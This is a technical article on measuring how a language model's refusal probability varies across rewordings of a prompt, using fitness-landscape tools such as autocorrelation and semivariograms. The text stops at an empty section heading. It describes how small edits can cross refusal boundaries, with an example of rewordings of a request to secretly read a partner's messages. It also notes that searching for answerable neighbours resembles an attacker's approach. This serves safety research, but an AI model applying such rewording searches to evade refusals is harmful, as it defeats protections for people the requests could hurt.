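# The Shape of Refusal Across Prompts and What It Says About the Depth of Safety Training

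## Refusal training and the idea of a landscape over prompts

A language model refuses when it declines to do what the user asked. Companies that release chat models train them to refuse requests for help with, say, weapons, fraud or stalking, and to answer nearly everything else. Even so, a model can refuse a request in one wording and answer it in another. One way to study this is to imagine every possible prompt laid out on a map, with height showing how likely the model is to refuse. Refusal might form wide plateaus, where rewording a prompt rarely gets an answer, or narrow ridges, where a small change in wording often does. The shape bears on whether safety training changes how a model handles harm or only adds a thin habit on top of what the model already does.

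### Tokens, weights and activations

A language model reads a prompt (the text a user sends) as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

The computation depends on the model's weights, which are often a billion or more numbers. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay the same for every prompt people give the model. Activations are the temporary numbers that the model computes on the way from a prompt to the next token, and they change with the prompt.

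### How a model learns to refuse

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text and leaves it with little tendency to refuse requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Gemma-7B, an open model from Google. The pretrained version gave harmful answers to 85.4% of them, compared with 2.1% for the safety-trained version.

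Most of that difference comes from two kinds of further training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model example prompts with example answers and adjust the weights to make those answers more probable. As *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets it out, the training lowers a penalty averaged over all the examples. The penalty for one example is

$$-\log P_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \log P_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) - \dots - \log P_\theta(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

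Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the tokens of the example answer, and $P_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to each token given the prompt and the earlier tokens. Some of the examples are ordinary questions with answers, and the rest are harmful prompts with refusals. The formula is the same for both kinds of example, so the model learns to imitate refusals as it does any other answer. Whether it refuses other prompts depends on how it generalises from the examples.

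Refusal training can work with a small share of refusal examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the training data and the model then answered safely on about 95% of toxic prompts. Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, has a similar mix. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), three safety datasets supply 110,295 of Olmo 3's roughly 2.1 million supervised examples, or about 5%.

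Preference training usually follows. Developers take two answers to the same prompt, mark one as chosen and the other as rejected, and train the model to favor the chosen one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on these pairs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate model to score answers, then rewards the language model for high scores. Preference pairs can also teach a model when not to refuse. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the pair for a harmless prompt has a helpful answer as the chosen one and a needless refusal as the rejected one. Most harmful prompts in that project produced no pair because the model had already stopped complying with them after supervised training.

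The preference stage can include little direct training on refusal. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reran Ai2's public recipe for a small model, OLMo 2 1B, with 866,138 supervised examples and then 378,301 preference pairs. None of the preference sources carries a safety label, although some pairs reuse safety prompts from the supervised stage. A model is therefore trained on refusals for only a small, scattered set of prompts, and its behaviour on all other prompts is extrapolation. The shape of refusal has to be measured because it can't be determined from the training data.

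Some developers also train on written reasoning that justifies each safety decision, which *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) treats as a separate method. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier ChatGPT models learned a "refusal boundary", where they either complied in full or refused outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead rewarded each answer by the product $r = h \cdot s$, where $h$ scores helpfulness and $s$ scores safety, both from 0 to 1. An unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, but a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail can still score well. A fall in such a model's refusal rate therefore does not necessarily mean a rise in harm.

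### How researchers score a refusal

The simplest way to detect a refusal is to search the answer for stock phrases. This worked well for early chat models, which were formulaic. Qi and colleagues found that Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers to harmful instructions with either "I cannot" or "I apologize". It works less well for later models. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) lists soft refusals, partial help, and compliance after a safety warning as cases that fixed rules handle badly. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) adds that phrase matching undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models by an amount that depends on each model's style. Phrase matching can therefore rank two models in the wrong order.

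Most recent studies therefore ask a second language model, the judge, to label each answer. Judges make mistakes too, sometimes in the opposite direction. For *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three people reread 500 answers that a small judge model had labelled as refusals, and found a substantive answer in 27.2% of them. A judge can also refuse to score some questions, as Claude did for two of the six safety questions, for every model, in the tests behind *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026). The published average left those two out without comment.

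Human coding is slow, but it provides labels for checking a model judge. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), annotators labelled 100 responses by hand, and the researchers compared GPT-5.5's labels with the human ones before using the model to label all 3,200 responses. Agreement was moderate to high.

Even with a perfect judge, a prompt would not have one fixed label, because the model picks its tokens partly at random. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four open models 876 harmful prompts, 20 times each, while varying the random seed and the temperature (the setting that controls how random the picks are). A judge labelled every response as refusal, partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts changed label at least once.

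Some of this instability comes from the labels. The average share of changing prompts was 24.9%, but it drops to 11.4% if partial answers count as refusals. Some comes from the judge, since two judges agreed on only 89.1% of the responses they both labelled. But a good part seems to come from the model, and it is concentrated in requests whose harm is debatable. On Llama 3.1 8B, 89.3% of copyright requests were unstable by Larsen's measure, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests.

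It makes sense to map the refusal probability $p$, the chance that a model declines a given prompt. If $k$ of $n$ sampled answers are refusals, the estimate of $p$ is $k/n$, with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At $p = 0.5$ and 20 samples, the error is about 0.11. With a single sample per prompt, two neighbouring prompts that both have $p = 0.5$ will get opposite labels half the time, which a careless tester would mistake for a sharp change in refusal probability.

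### The model and the product around it

Everything so far concerns a model on its own, but most people use models through products that add filters. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback*, several current Claude models have safety classifiers that can decline a request before any output appears or cut off an answer partway. A customer can have the declined request passed to another Claude model, and for about an hour, later turns of that conversation may go directly to the second model.

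Suppose the filter stops prompt $x$ with probability $c(x)$, and the model behind it refuses whatever gets through with probability $p(x)$. A tester on the outside sees a refusal rate of

$$c(x) + (1 - c(x))\,p(x)$$

Where $c$ is close to 1, the model's own behaviour is hardly visible. Two products can also share the same weights but differ in their refusals. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable.

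This has already affected published results. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis included answers from the fallback model when it scored Fable 5, so the scores mixed the two models' performance. The problem is worse for a study of rewordings, since two versions of the same prompt may go to different models. Researchers who run an open-weight model on their own machines can leave the filters out.

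### A landscape is three things

The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape in 1932 as a picture of evolution. Each location in the landscape is a genotype, and its elevation is the genotype's fitness (Huang, Zhou and Li, 2025, *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA*). The idea has since spread to optimisation and other fields. *Nearest-Better Network for Visualizing and Analyzing Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2025) defines a landscape more generally as a set of points, a notion of which points are near each other, and a function that assigns a number to each point.

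People tend to forget that a landscape depends on which points count as neighbours. Jain and Krug (2006), in *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes*, stress that the geometry of the space depends on the moves that turn one sequence into another. For example, among strings of four binary digits, 0110 and 1110 are neighbours if a move flips one digit. If a move instead swaps two digits, no number of moves connects them, because swapping never changes how many 1s a string has. The two rules give different landscapes even though the strings and their values are the same.

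For refusal, the points are prompts and the value is the refusal probability. (There is a precedent in *SAGE* (2026), where the points are also prompts but the value is accuracy on a task.) The neighbour rule is up to the researcher: a changed character, a swapped word, a paraphrase. Jain and Krug's formula for the number of sequences exactly $d$ substitutions away gives a sense of the scale. For a sequence of $N$ letters from an alphabet of size $\ell$, it is

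$$\alpha_d = \binom{N}{d}(\ell - 1)^d$$

A prompt of 20 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, has about two million neighbours that differ by one token substitution and 1.9 trillion that differ by two. Most are gibberish. Counting only paraphrases as neighbours limits the set to sentences people might write, but it makes "one step" much harder to define.

Given a rule, a refusal basin is a connected region of prompts in which refusal probability stays high under small edits. A compliance region is a connected region of harmful prompts that the model answers. The refusal boundary lies where the model passes from mostly refusing to mostly answering. A refusal basin involves no search, unlike the narrower "basin of attraction" in optimisation, which is the set of points from which a local search reaches the same optimum.

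### Two pictures of the same request

The example below uses the request "How can I read my partner's text messages without them knowing?" and a few rewordings. The probabilities are invented to show what each picture would look like.

| Prompt | Broad basin | Thin boundary |
|---|---|---|
| How can I read my partner's text messages without them knowing? | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| how can i read my partners text mesages without them knowing | 0.98 | 0.85 |
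| What is a way to read my partner's texts in secret? | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Is there a way to see my partner's messages without telling them? | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| How can I tell if someone is reading my text messages? | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A tester who tried only the first prompt could not tell the columns apart. The last prompt shares most of its words with the others but is harmless, so a good model should answer it. A refusal boundary close to a harmful prompt is therefore a defect only when an edit crosses it without changing the harm, so a fair test has to use edits that preserve the harm.

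Both pictures can also be true of one model, because how wide a basin looks depends on whether the edits are random or chosen. If the model refuses 99.9% of the two million single-token neighbours of a harmful prompt, a random sample will make the basin look broad. But the model still answers the other 2,000, and somebody who searches for them may find one.

### Three senses of depth, and breadth

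When researchers call safety training shallow or deep, they can mean at least three different things.

Token depth is how far into an answer safety training affects the model's output. Qi and colleagues call alignment shallow when it mainly changes the first few tokens, a pattern they found in Llama and Gemma models.

Semantic depth is whether the model reacts to the harm in a request or to its surface wording. Yuan and colleagues show that OpenAI's o3, a model trained to refuse, gave full technical details in response to one prompt but flatly refused another that asked for the same information in more suspicious terms. Surface wording can also cause false refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) lists "inject", "drop" and "execute" as words that can trigger a refusal even though they are everyday terms in database work. The test set XSTest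 checks for false refusals using safe and unsafe prompts with matching structure.

Weight depth is how well refusal survives changes to the weights. One test is to train the model further on something harmless, such as school mathematics problems, and count its refusals again. Another is to change the weights at random and look for a "safety basin", a region around the original weights in which refusals stay intact.

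Breadth in prompt space is a fourth property, and it can occur without the others. A model that refused every prompt would have the broadest possible basin and no semantic depth. A crude word filter would do nearly as well on any rewording that kept the forbidden word. Reliable refusal of plain requests doesn't guarantee weight depth either. Qi and colleagues raised a Llama-2 chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% with six steps of training on 100 harmful examples. Breadth is more closely linked to semantic depth, but only in one direction. A model that responds to harm itself should refuse every rewording that keeps the harm, so a narrow basin across such rewordings is evidence against semantic depth. A wide basin doesn't establish semantic depth, because a long list of suspicious words could also produce one.

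## How random walks and autocorrelation measure the shape of a landscape

Even a short prompt has far more neighbours than anyone can test, so researchers have to infer the shape of a landscape from a sample. The standard method comes from evolutionary theory. Weinberger (1990), in *Correlated and Uncorrelated Fitness Landscapes and How to Tell the Difference*, proposed taking a random walk across the landscape, recording the value at each step, and calculating how quickly the correlation between values falls as the number of steps between them grows. It falls slowly on a smooth landscape, where points several steps apart still have similar values, and quickly on a rugged one, where even neighbouring points can have very different values.

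### Weinberger's method

The walk starts at a random prompt and moves at each step to a random neighbour of the current one. The researcher records the refusal probability at each step, which gives a list of numbers in the order of the walk. In the formulas below, $x_t$ is the prompt at step $t$ and $f(x_t)$ is its refusal probability.

The autocorrelation at lag $k$ compares each value with the value $k$ steps later:

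$$\rho(k) = \frac{E[f(x_t)\,f(x_{t+k})] - E[f(x_t)]\,E[f(x_{t+k})]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x_t))}$$

If $\rho(k)$ is close to 1, points $k$ steps apart have similar values. If it is close to 0, their values are unrelated. For a real walk of $L$ steps with average value $\bar f$, the usual estimate is

$$r(k) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L-k}(f(x_t)-\bar f)(f(x_{t+k})-\bar f)}{\sum_{t=1}^{L}(f(x_t)-\bar f)^2}$$

On many landscapes the autocorrelation shrinks by the same factor at every step, so that $\rho(k) = \rho(1)^k$. This is the same as $e^{-k/\tau}$, where

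$$\tau = -\frac{1}{\ln \rho(1)}$$

$\tau$ is the correlation length. The correlation falls to about 0.37 after $\tau$ steps and to about 0.05 after $3\tau$. The correlation length is 19.5 steps for a landscape with $\rho(1) = 0.95$ and 1.4 steps for one with $\rho(1) = 0.5$.

Weinberger also worked out how values are distributed one step from a given point. If the landscape's values follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the neighbours of a point with value $x$ have mean $\mu + \rho(1)(x - \mu)$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho(1)^2}$. At $\rho(1) = 0.95$, the neighbours of a point $2\sigma$ above the landscape's mean average $1.9\sigma$ above that mean, with a standard deviation of only $0.31\sigma$. At $\rho(1) = 0.1$, they average $0.2\sigma$ above it, and their standard deviation is almost as large as the whole landscape's.

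Weinberger tested the method on artificial landscapes with adjustable ruggedness. Each point is a string of $N$ binary digits. Each digit contributes a random amount that depends on its own value and on $k$ other digits (this $k$ is not the lag), and the value of the string is the average contribution. Flipping one digit redraws about $k+1$ of the $N$ contributions, so $\rho(1)$ should be $1 - (k+1)/N$. On walks of 2,048 steps with $N = 96$, the measured correlation lengths were 25, 11 and 1.4 for $k$ = 2, 8 and 48. The predicted lengths were close for the two more rugged landscapes but somewhat too high, at 31, for the smoothest.

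The method assumes that the walk chooses its steps without regard to the values, that the landscape is statistically isotropic (a walk has the same statistics wherever it starts), and that the autocorrelation falls roughly exponentially. Weinberger says the last assumption has to be checked case by case. When it fails, one number can't summarise the landscape, and Hordijk (1995), in *A Measure of Landscapes*, fits a fuller time-series model to the walk instead.

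The estimate also depends on the number and length of the walks. Huang and colleagues give 1,000 independent walks as a typical number for genetic landscapes, but researchers take fewer or shorter walks when each value requires a lot of computation. Rodrigues, Silva and Vanneschi (2020), in *A Study of Fitness Landscapes for Neuroevolution*, had to train a neural network to get each value, so they took ten walks of 30 steps and reported the spread of the ten results. The formula for $r(k)$ subtracts the walk's own average, so a short walk that never leaves one broad region loses most of the structure it was meant to measure.

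Rodrigues and colleagues also broke the first of Weinberger's assumptions. At each step they drew three neighbours and moved to the best one, to measure the part of the landscape their search algorithm would explore. The equivalent for refusal would be a walk that always moves to the prompt the model is least likely to refuse. That would be a reasonable way to study what an attacker encounters, but it would not give the autocorrelation of the whole landscape.

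### Refusals as a two-state chain

The simplest record of a walk is a list of labels, with 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer. Suppose the chance of a change depends only on the current label. Let $p$ be the chance per step of passing from refusal to answer (not the refusal probability, as earlier), and $q$ the chance of passing back. Over a long walk, the two kinds of change must balance, so the refusal rate $\pi$ satisfies $\pi p = (1-\pi)q$, which gives

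$$\pi = \frac{q}{p+q}$$

The chance that two neighbouring prompts both get refusals is $\pi(1-p)$. Subtracting $\pi^2$ gives the covariance, which simplifies to $\pi(1-\pi)(1-p-q)$. The variance of the labels is $\pi(1-\pi)$, so

$$\rho(1) = 1 - p - q$$

Here are two invented landscapes with the same refusal rate.

| | Answers in clusters | Answers scattered |
|---|---|---|
| $p$, refusal to answer | 0.02 | 0.09 |
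| $q$, answer to refusal | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Refusal rate | 90% | 90% |
| $\rho(1)$ | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Correlation length | 4.5 steps | 0.4 steps |
| Average run of refusals | 50 steps | 11 steps |
| Average run of answers | 5.6 steps | 1.2 steps |

An ordinary safety test would give both models the same score. But once someone gets an answer, the chance that the next small edit also gets one is 82% in the first landscape and 19% in the second. The first landscape has a few compliance regions of some width, while the second has many tiny ones.

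The table also shows a trap. The correlation length in the first column is 4.5 steps, although the average run of refusals is 50. When refusals are common, the correlation length mostly reflects the width of the compliance regions. If $p$ fell from 0.02 to 0.002, the average run of refusals would grow from 50 steps to 500, but the correlation length would only go from 4.5 to 5.0. Anyone who wants the breadth of refusal needs the refusal rate as well, because the average run of refusals is

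$$\frac{1}{p} = \frac{1}{(1-\pi)(1-\rho(1))}$$

Even this is measured in steps along a random walk. A 20-token prompt can never be more than 20 substitutions from where it started, so a run of 50 steps does not mean the basin is 50 edits wide.

### Why labels look rougher than the score behind them

A label doesn't show how close the model was to deciding the other way. Suppose a model refuses whenever some internal score is above a cutoff. A tiny change in the score can flip the label near the cutoff, while even a large change may not flip it farther away. The labels can therefore switch back and forth on a landscape where the score changes gradually.

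Engineers solved a version of this problem long ago for signals that a receiver reduces to plus or minus. If a Gaussian score has autocorrelation $a$ between neighbouring points, and the cutoff is at its mean, the autocorrelation of the labels is

$$\rho_{\text{label}} = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(a)$$

where $\pi$ is now the ordinary constant. *A Class of Random Binary Waveforms With Impulse-Like Autocorrelation* (2020) calls this the arcsine law, or Van Vleck's formula. With $a = 0.95$ it gives about 0.80. That looks like a modest loss until one converts it into correlation lengths: the score has a length of 19.5 steps and the labels have a length of 4.4.

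In principle, one can recover the score's correlation from the labels. *Optimal Correlation Estimators for Quantized Signals* (Johnson, Chou and Gwinn, 2012) shows that its maximum-likelihood estimate is $\sin(\pi r/2)$, where $r$ is the correlation of the labels. But this formula needs a cutoff at the mean, which would make the model refuse half the time. If the model refuses 90% of the time, a score with $a = 0.95$ produces labels with a correlation of about 0.75, and the formula gives 0.93 instead of 0.95.

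Estimating the refusal probability $f$ at each step from repeated answers avoids the problem and is a better approach. In some cases, the log-odds of refusal, $\ln\frac{f}{1-f}$, are more useful still. Refusal probabilities deep inside a basin are all close to 1, so a fall from 0.999 to 0.99 is hard to notice. In log-odds, it is a fall from 6.9 to 4.6, about the same size as a fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.5. The log-odds along a walk can therefore reveal an approaching boundary well before the model starts to answer.

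Estimating log-odds requires many samples or direct access to the model's token probabilities. If all 20 sampled responses are refusals, the estimated log-odds of refusal are infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the counts of both refusals and answers, but this caps the estimate from 20 samples at 3.7, however firmly the model refuses the prompt.

### Sampling noise

Estimating a probability from a few answers adds error at every step. The errors at different steps are independent, so they add nothing to the covariance between steps, but they do add to the variance in the denominator. If the true values have variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors have average variance $v$, the measured autocorrelation at every lag from 1 upwards is

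$$\rho_{\text{measured}}(k) = \rho(k)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + v}$$

With $n$ answers per prompt, $v$ is the average of $f(1-f)/n$. If refusal probability along a walk averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the true $\rho(1)$ is 0.95, the expected measurement of $\rho(1)$ is 0.87 with 20 answers per prompt and 0.34 with one. With one answer per prompt, the apparent correlation length is less than one step, compared with a true length of 19.5 steps.

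The same thing happens in biology. The review *How far can you go?* cites Song and Zhang's finding that errors in estimating fitness make protein landscapes look more rugged than they are. It adds that sampling too few points has the opposite effect, because it tends to smooth out the peaks.

Noise of this kind lowers the autocorrelation by the same factor at every lag, so the ratio of $\rho(2)$ to $\rho(1)$ stays the same. A researcher can therefore estimate the correlation length from how fast the autocorrelation falls after lag 1, without relying on its value at lag 1. Hordijk's time-series approach can account for this noise, since an exponentially correlated walk with independent errors is one of the standard models it can fit.

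### Flat plateaus

If a model refuses every prompt on a walk, the variance is zero and the autocorrelation is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. This may be the usual result for a well-trained model and a plainly harmful request.

Nearly flat walks are more likely to mislead, because the formula does give a number for them. Suppose a model refuses 199 of 200 prompts and answers one in the middle. Then $r(1) = -0.005$, which on the usual reading means a completely rugged landscape. If the model had also answered the next prompt, $r(1)$ would be 0.49. Changing one label moves the result halfway up the scale, even though both landscapes are best described as a broad plateau with a small hole.

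The same practical problem occurs elsewhere. In *Fitness Landscape of the Cellular Automata Majority Problem*, Verel, Collard and colleagues (2007) studied simple rules for deciding whether a row of digits has more 0s or 1s. They scored each rule by the share of rows it got right. Of 4,000 random rules, 3,979 scored zero. They left out the autocorrelation because it was not significant.

Plateaus can also raise autocorrelation. In *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation*, Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri (2025) took 1,000-step walks on landscapes from 23 web services, where the value was how close a software test came to triggering a given branch of the code. The average autocorrelation was 0.865, which they interpreted as smooth. But the longest stretch without any change in value took up 82% of the walk on average, so much of that smoothness came from plateaus. In the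 artificial landscapes of *From Royal Road to Epistatic Road for Variable Length Evolution Algorithm* (2007), flat areas kept the correlation high even as the number of peaks grew.

What these cases need is a measure of neutrality, the extent to which neighbouring points have the same value. Sahin and colleagues use the longest unchanged stretch as a share of the walk, which they call neutrality distance, and the number of separate level stretches divided by the number of steps, which they call neutrality volume. They combine these with measures of ruggedness that turn the walk into a string of three symbols: up, down and flat. A step counts as flat if the value changes by no more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. Information content is then the entropy of neighbouring symbols that differ,

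$$H(\epsilon) = -\sum_{a \neq b} P_{ab}\log_6 P_{ab}$$

where $P_{ab}$ is the share of neighbouring pairs in which symbol $b$ follows symbol $a$. Partial information content deletes the flat symbols and any repeats, then divides what is left by the original length. It is 0 for a flat walk and 1 for a walk that reverses direction at every step.

For the walk with one answer in 200, neutrality distance is about 0.5, information content is about 0.04 and partial information content is 0.01. All three fit a mostly flat landscape, whereas autocorrelation suggested the opposite. Sahin and colleagues point out that a landscape can be both neutral and rugged. A plateau of refusals with many isolated holes would be an example.

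A study of refusal probabilities needs a rule for when two noisy values count as equal. Verel, Collard and colleagues, whose values were also proportions, treated two neighbours as equal unless a statistical test separated them with 95% confidence. They could distinguish 113 levels between 0 and 1 with 10,000 trials per point, but only 12 with 100 trials. A refusal study with 20 answers per prompt could distinguish about five levels.

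They then used this test to measure how far plateaus extend. Each walk had to move further from its starting point at every step, and could only visit points whose values passed the test as equal. On a plateau at a value of 0.5, the walks averaged 108 steps out of a possible 128. On a higher plateau, at about 0.76, they averaged 33. A similar walk from a refused prompt seems to measure the breadth of a refusal basin more directly than autocorrelation does. Each new prompt would need to be compared with the starting prompt as well as the previous one, or refusal probability could fall in steps too small for the test to detect.

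A plateau may still have structure at its edges. Verel, Collard and Clergue (2007), in *Measuring the Evolvability Landscape to study Neutrality*, walk along a plateau, record the best value among each point's neighbours, and compute the autocorrelation of those values. On a standard logic puzzle, the correlation length was around 2 steps with 16 variables and around 5 with 64, so the ways off the plateau were not randomly placed. For refusal, the equivalent value is the lowest refusal probability among a prompt's neighbours. A longer correlation length would mean that weak spots cluster in certain parts of the basin rather than being scattered across it.

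### The step rule and drift

A landscape's autocorrelation depends on the rule for taking steps. Rodrigues and colleagues evolved networks to recognise handwritten digits, and compared different kinds of step on that same task. They counted a landscape as smooth if the correlation was above 0.15. Changing a network's layer settings or its learning settings gave a smooth landscape. Adding or deleting whole layers gave a rougher one, where the correlation at four steps apart was below the threshold.

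The gap between step rules is likely to be larger for prompts. Changing one character usually preserves the meaning, whereas a paraphrase can replace every word. A correlation length of 20 character edits might cover only a few words, and a length of two paraphrases might cover a complete change of style, so the two numbers can't be compared directly. A third option is to convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure the distance between embeddings. This puts different kinds of edit on one scale, but the distances are only as reliable as the embedding, which may place two prompts that differ by a "not" very close together.

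A long walk can also drift away from the original harmful request. If each paraphrase has a 98% chance of preserving the harm, only 36% of walks still have a harmful prompt after 50 steps. When the model answers the harmless prompts at the end of a walk, the record looks like a refusal basin with an edge. It may also look smooth, because a long run of refusals is followed by a long run of answers.

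One remedy is to check each new prompt against the original request and reject any step that removes the original harm. This is compatible with Weinberger's condition as long as the check ignores whether the tested model refuses. That might be hard to guarantee if a language model with similar safety training does the checking, because it may classify as harmful the same wordings that trigger refusals. Taking many short walks from the original request would also limit drift, but would measure only the landscape near that request.

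### When the average differs between regions

Isotropy is a doubtful assumption for refusal. In Larsen's tests, most copyright requests got unstable labels and no self-harm request did, so walks that start in different topics will have different statistics. Pooling them can create correlations that exist in neither topic. Suppose a model refuses every prompt in one topic with probability 0.9 and every prompt in another with probability 0.5, and half the prompts come from each. The overall average is 0.7, so every prompt in the first topic is 0.2 above it and every prompt in the second is 0.2 below. The calculation therefore gives a correlation of 1 within topics and −1 between them, even though each topic is flat.

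*SAGE* ran into this problem with task accuracy, because its prompts clustered by strategy and a single average produced spurious negative correlations. It used the semivariogram instead, a tool from geostatistics that compares values with each other and never with an average:

$$\gamma(d) = \frac{1}{2|P_d|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P_d}(f_i - f_j)^2$$

Here $P_d$ is the set of all pairs of prompts at a distance of about $d$. A low value means that prompts at that distance have similar values. The prompts don't have to come from a walk, since any collection with a distance between each pair will do. *SAGE* sorted its pairs into 15 groups by embedding distance, with equal numbers in each, and fitted the curve

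$$\gamma(d) = c_0 + c_1(1 - e^{-d/a})$$

The curve starts at $c_0$, the nugget, and levels off at $c_0 + c_1$, the sill. The range $a$ sets how quickly the curve rises. The implied autocorrelation is $e^{-d/a}$, so $a$ acts as a correlation length in units of distance, and the fitted autocorrelation can't be negative, whatever the data. *SAGE* found a roughly fourfold difference in range between tasks. It describes $a$ as the distance at which values become effectively uncorrelated, but under this formula the correlation at that distance is still 0.37.

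*SAGE* treats the nugget as measurement noise, which keeps that noise out of the estimate of the range. For refusal, the nugget itself could be informative. Sampling error alone should produce a nugget equal to the average of $f(1-f)/n$. If the fitted nugget is clearly larger, some of the variation is real and happens over distances shorter than any in the sample, as it would if thin boundaries ran between close rewordings.

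Differences between regions still affect the semivariogram. In the example with two topics, it is correctly zero for pairs within a topic, but pairs with one prompt in each topic differ by 0.4 and give a value of 0.08. The semivariogram is therefore most reliable at short distances, where both prompts usually belong to the same region. To measure the shape at longer distances, it would be better to fit each topic separately.

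## Autocorrelation measured on prompts, and how to measure it for refusal

At least two studies have measured how accuracy on a task varies across a landscape of prompts. Neither measured refusal, but a study of refusal would face the same difficulties.

### Two sets of prompts for one task

*Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering* (Hintze, 2025) studied prompts that ask a model to find errors. It tested each prompt on 100 pairs of statements, each made up of a correct statement and a copy with one error added. There were ten pairs for each of ten kinds of error, such as spelling, logic and physics. One instance of Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, followed the prompt and judged the statements. A second instance compared those judgements with the right answers, which gave an accuracy for each prompt.

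Hintze built two sets of prompts. The systematic set used a single template that tells the model which kinds of error to watch for, filled in with every combination of ten kinds, for a total of $2^{10}$, or 1,024, prompts. For the diverse set, an algorithm started from one prompt and generated variations over 1,000 rounds, favoring those far from their ten nearest neighbours. Hintze measured distance as the cosine distance between embeddings, which is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

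Hintze then grouped pairs of prompts by distance and calculated how strongly their accuracies correlated in each group. In the systematic set, the correlation fell steadily with distance, which Hintze interpreted as a sign of a smooth landscape. In the diverse set, the correlation was low for the closest pairs, peaked at a distance of about 0.3 and then fell, which Hintze interpreted as a sign of a rugged landscape.

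These labels come from the shapes of the two curves, but the heights suggest different labels. The correlation stays below 0.2 in the systematic set, even for the closest pairs, and reaches roughly 0.6 in the diverse set. *Revealing Domain-Spatiality Patterns for Configuration Tuning* (2026), a paper on software settings, counts an autocorrelation of 0.5 or more as smooth and 0.2 or less as highly rugged. By that rule, the systematic set, which was labeled smooth, is highly rugged at every distance.

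Noise may be part of the reason. Accuracies in the systematic set ran only from about 0.40 to 0.65. If the model judged each of the 200 statements once, chance could give a prompt's accuracy a standard deviation of up to 0.035. A sample of 1,024 values from a normal distribution with that standard deviation would typically span about 0.23. Much of the variation between systematic prompts could therefore be random error, which lowers the correlation at every distance. Accuracies in the diverse set ran from near 0 to above 0.6, so the same error would matter much less.

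The hump may simply reflect groups of prompts that perform alike, which the several separate peaks in the diverse prompts' accuracies suggest. If prompts in the same group are typically about 0.3 apart, the correlation will be highest at that distance. The algorithm left few pairs at shorter distances, so the estimate there is unreliable. Hintze found the same hump for nearly all ten kinds of error, but this adds little evidence because all ten curves use the same prompts at the same distances.

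### Walks with nowhere to go

Hintze also tested how far small changes could improve a bad prompt, starting 100 random walks from each of the 50 least accurate prompts in each set. Each step moved to a random prompt within a fixed distance of the current one, whether or not it was more accurate. A walk ended after 50 steps, after 10 steps in a row without improvement, or when no prompt was within reach. Hintze repeated the test for 50 distance limits from 0.002 to 1.225 and averaged the best accuracy the walks reached.

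In the systematic set, this average rose from 0.458 to 0.61 as the limit increased to 0.063, and larger limits added little. In the diverse set, it stayed at about 0.086 until the limit was between 0.4 and 0.5, then jumped to 0.54. Hintze takes this as strong confirmation that the diverse landscape is rugged and that small changes can't escape its low points.

But the two closest prompts in the diverse set are 0.102 apart. Under any smaller limit, every walk ended where it began, so the 0.086 must be the average accuracy of the 50 starting prompts. Somewhat larger limits may have let only a few walks move, since 0.102 is the smallest gap and the algorithm had pushed the prompts apart. Hintze doesn't report how many neighbours the starting prompts had at each limit. If most had none until the limit reached 0.4, the same jump would occur even on a perfectly smooth landscape.

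The quick gains in the systematic set aren't evidence of smoothness either. On a smooth landscape, the prompts near a bad prompt are also bad, and these walks did not favor better ones. The most distant prompts in the set are only 0.385 apart, so a walk of 50 steps of 0.063 can easily cross it. The walks may have reached a good prompt just by passing through enough of them.

The results do support Hintze's main conclusion that the measured landscape depends on how the researcher generates the prompts. For the same model and task, the correlation at a distance of 0.3 is close to zero in one set of prompts and roughly 0.6 in the other.

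This is a general problem with landscape measures. *Exploratory Landscape Analysis is Strongly Sensitive to the Sampling Strategy* (Renau, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) estimated 46 landscape measures for each of 24 standard test functions, using five methods of choosing points. More points made each method's estimates more consistent, but the methods converged on different values for many measures, including information content, one of the ruggedness measures described above. Renau and colleagues also trained a decision tree to recognise each function from its measures. When trained on measures computed from 3,125 points chosen by one method, the tree was right 99.6% of the time on new measures from that method, but only 30% to 69% of the time on measures from the other four.

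A correlation length for refusal would therefore depend on the set of prompts as well as the model. We can meaningfully compare two models on the same prompts, but not numbers from studies that generated their prompts differently.

### Semivariograms for three tasks

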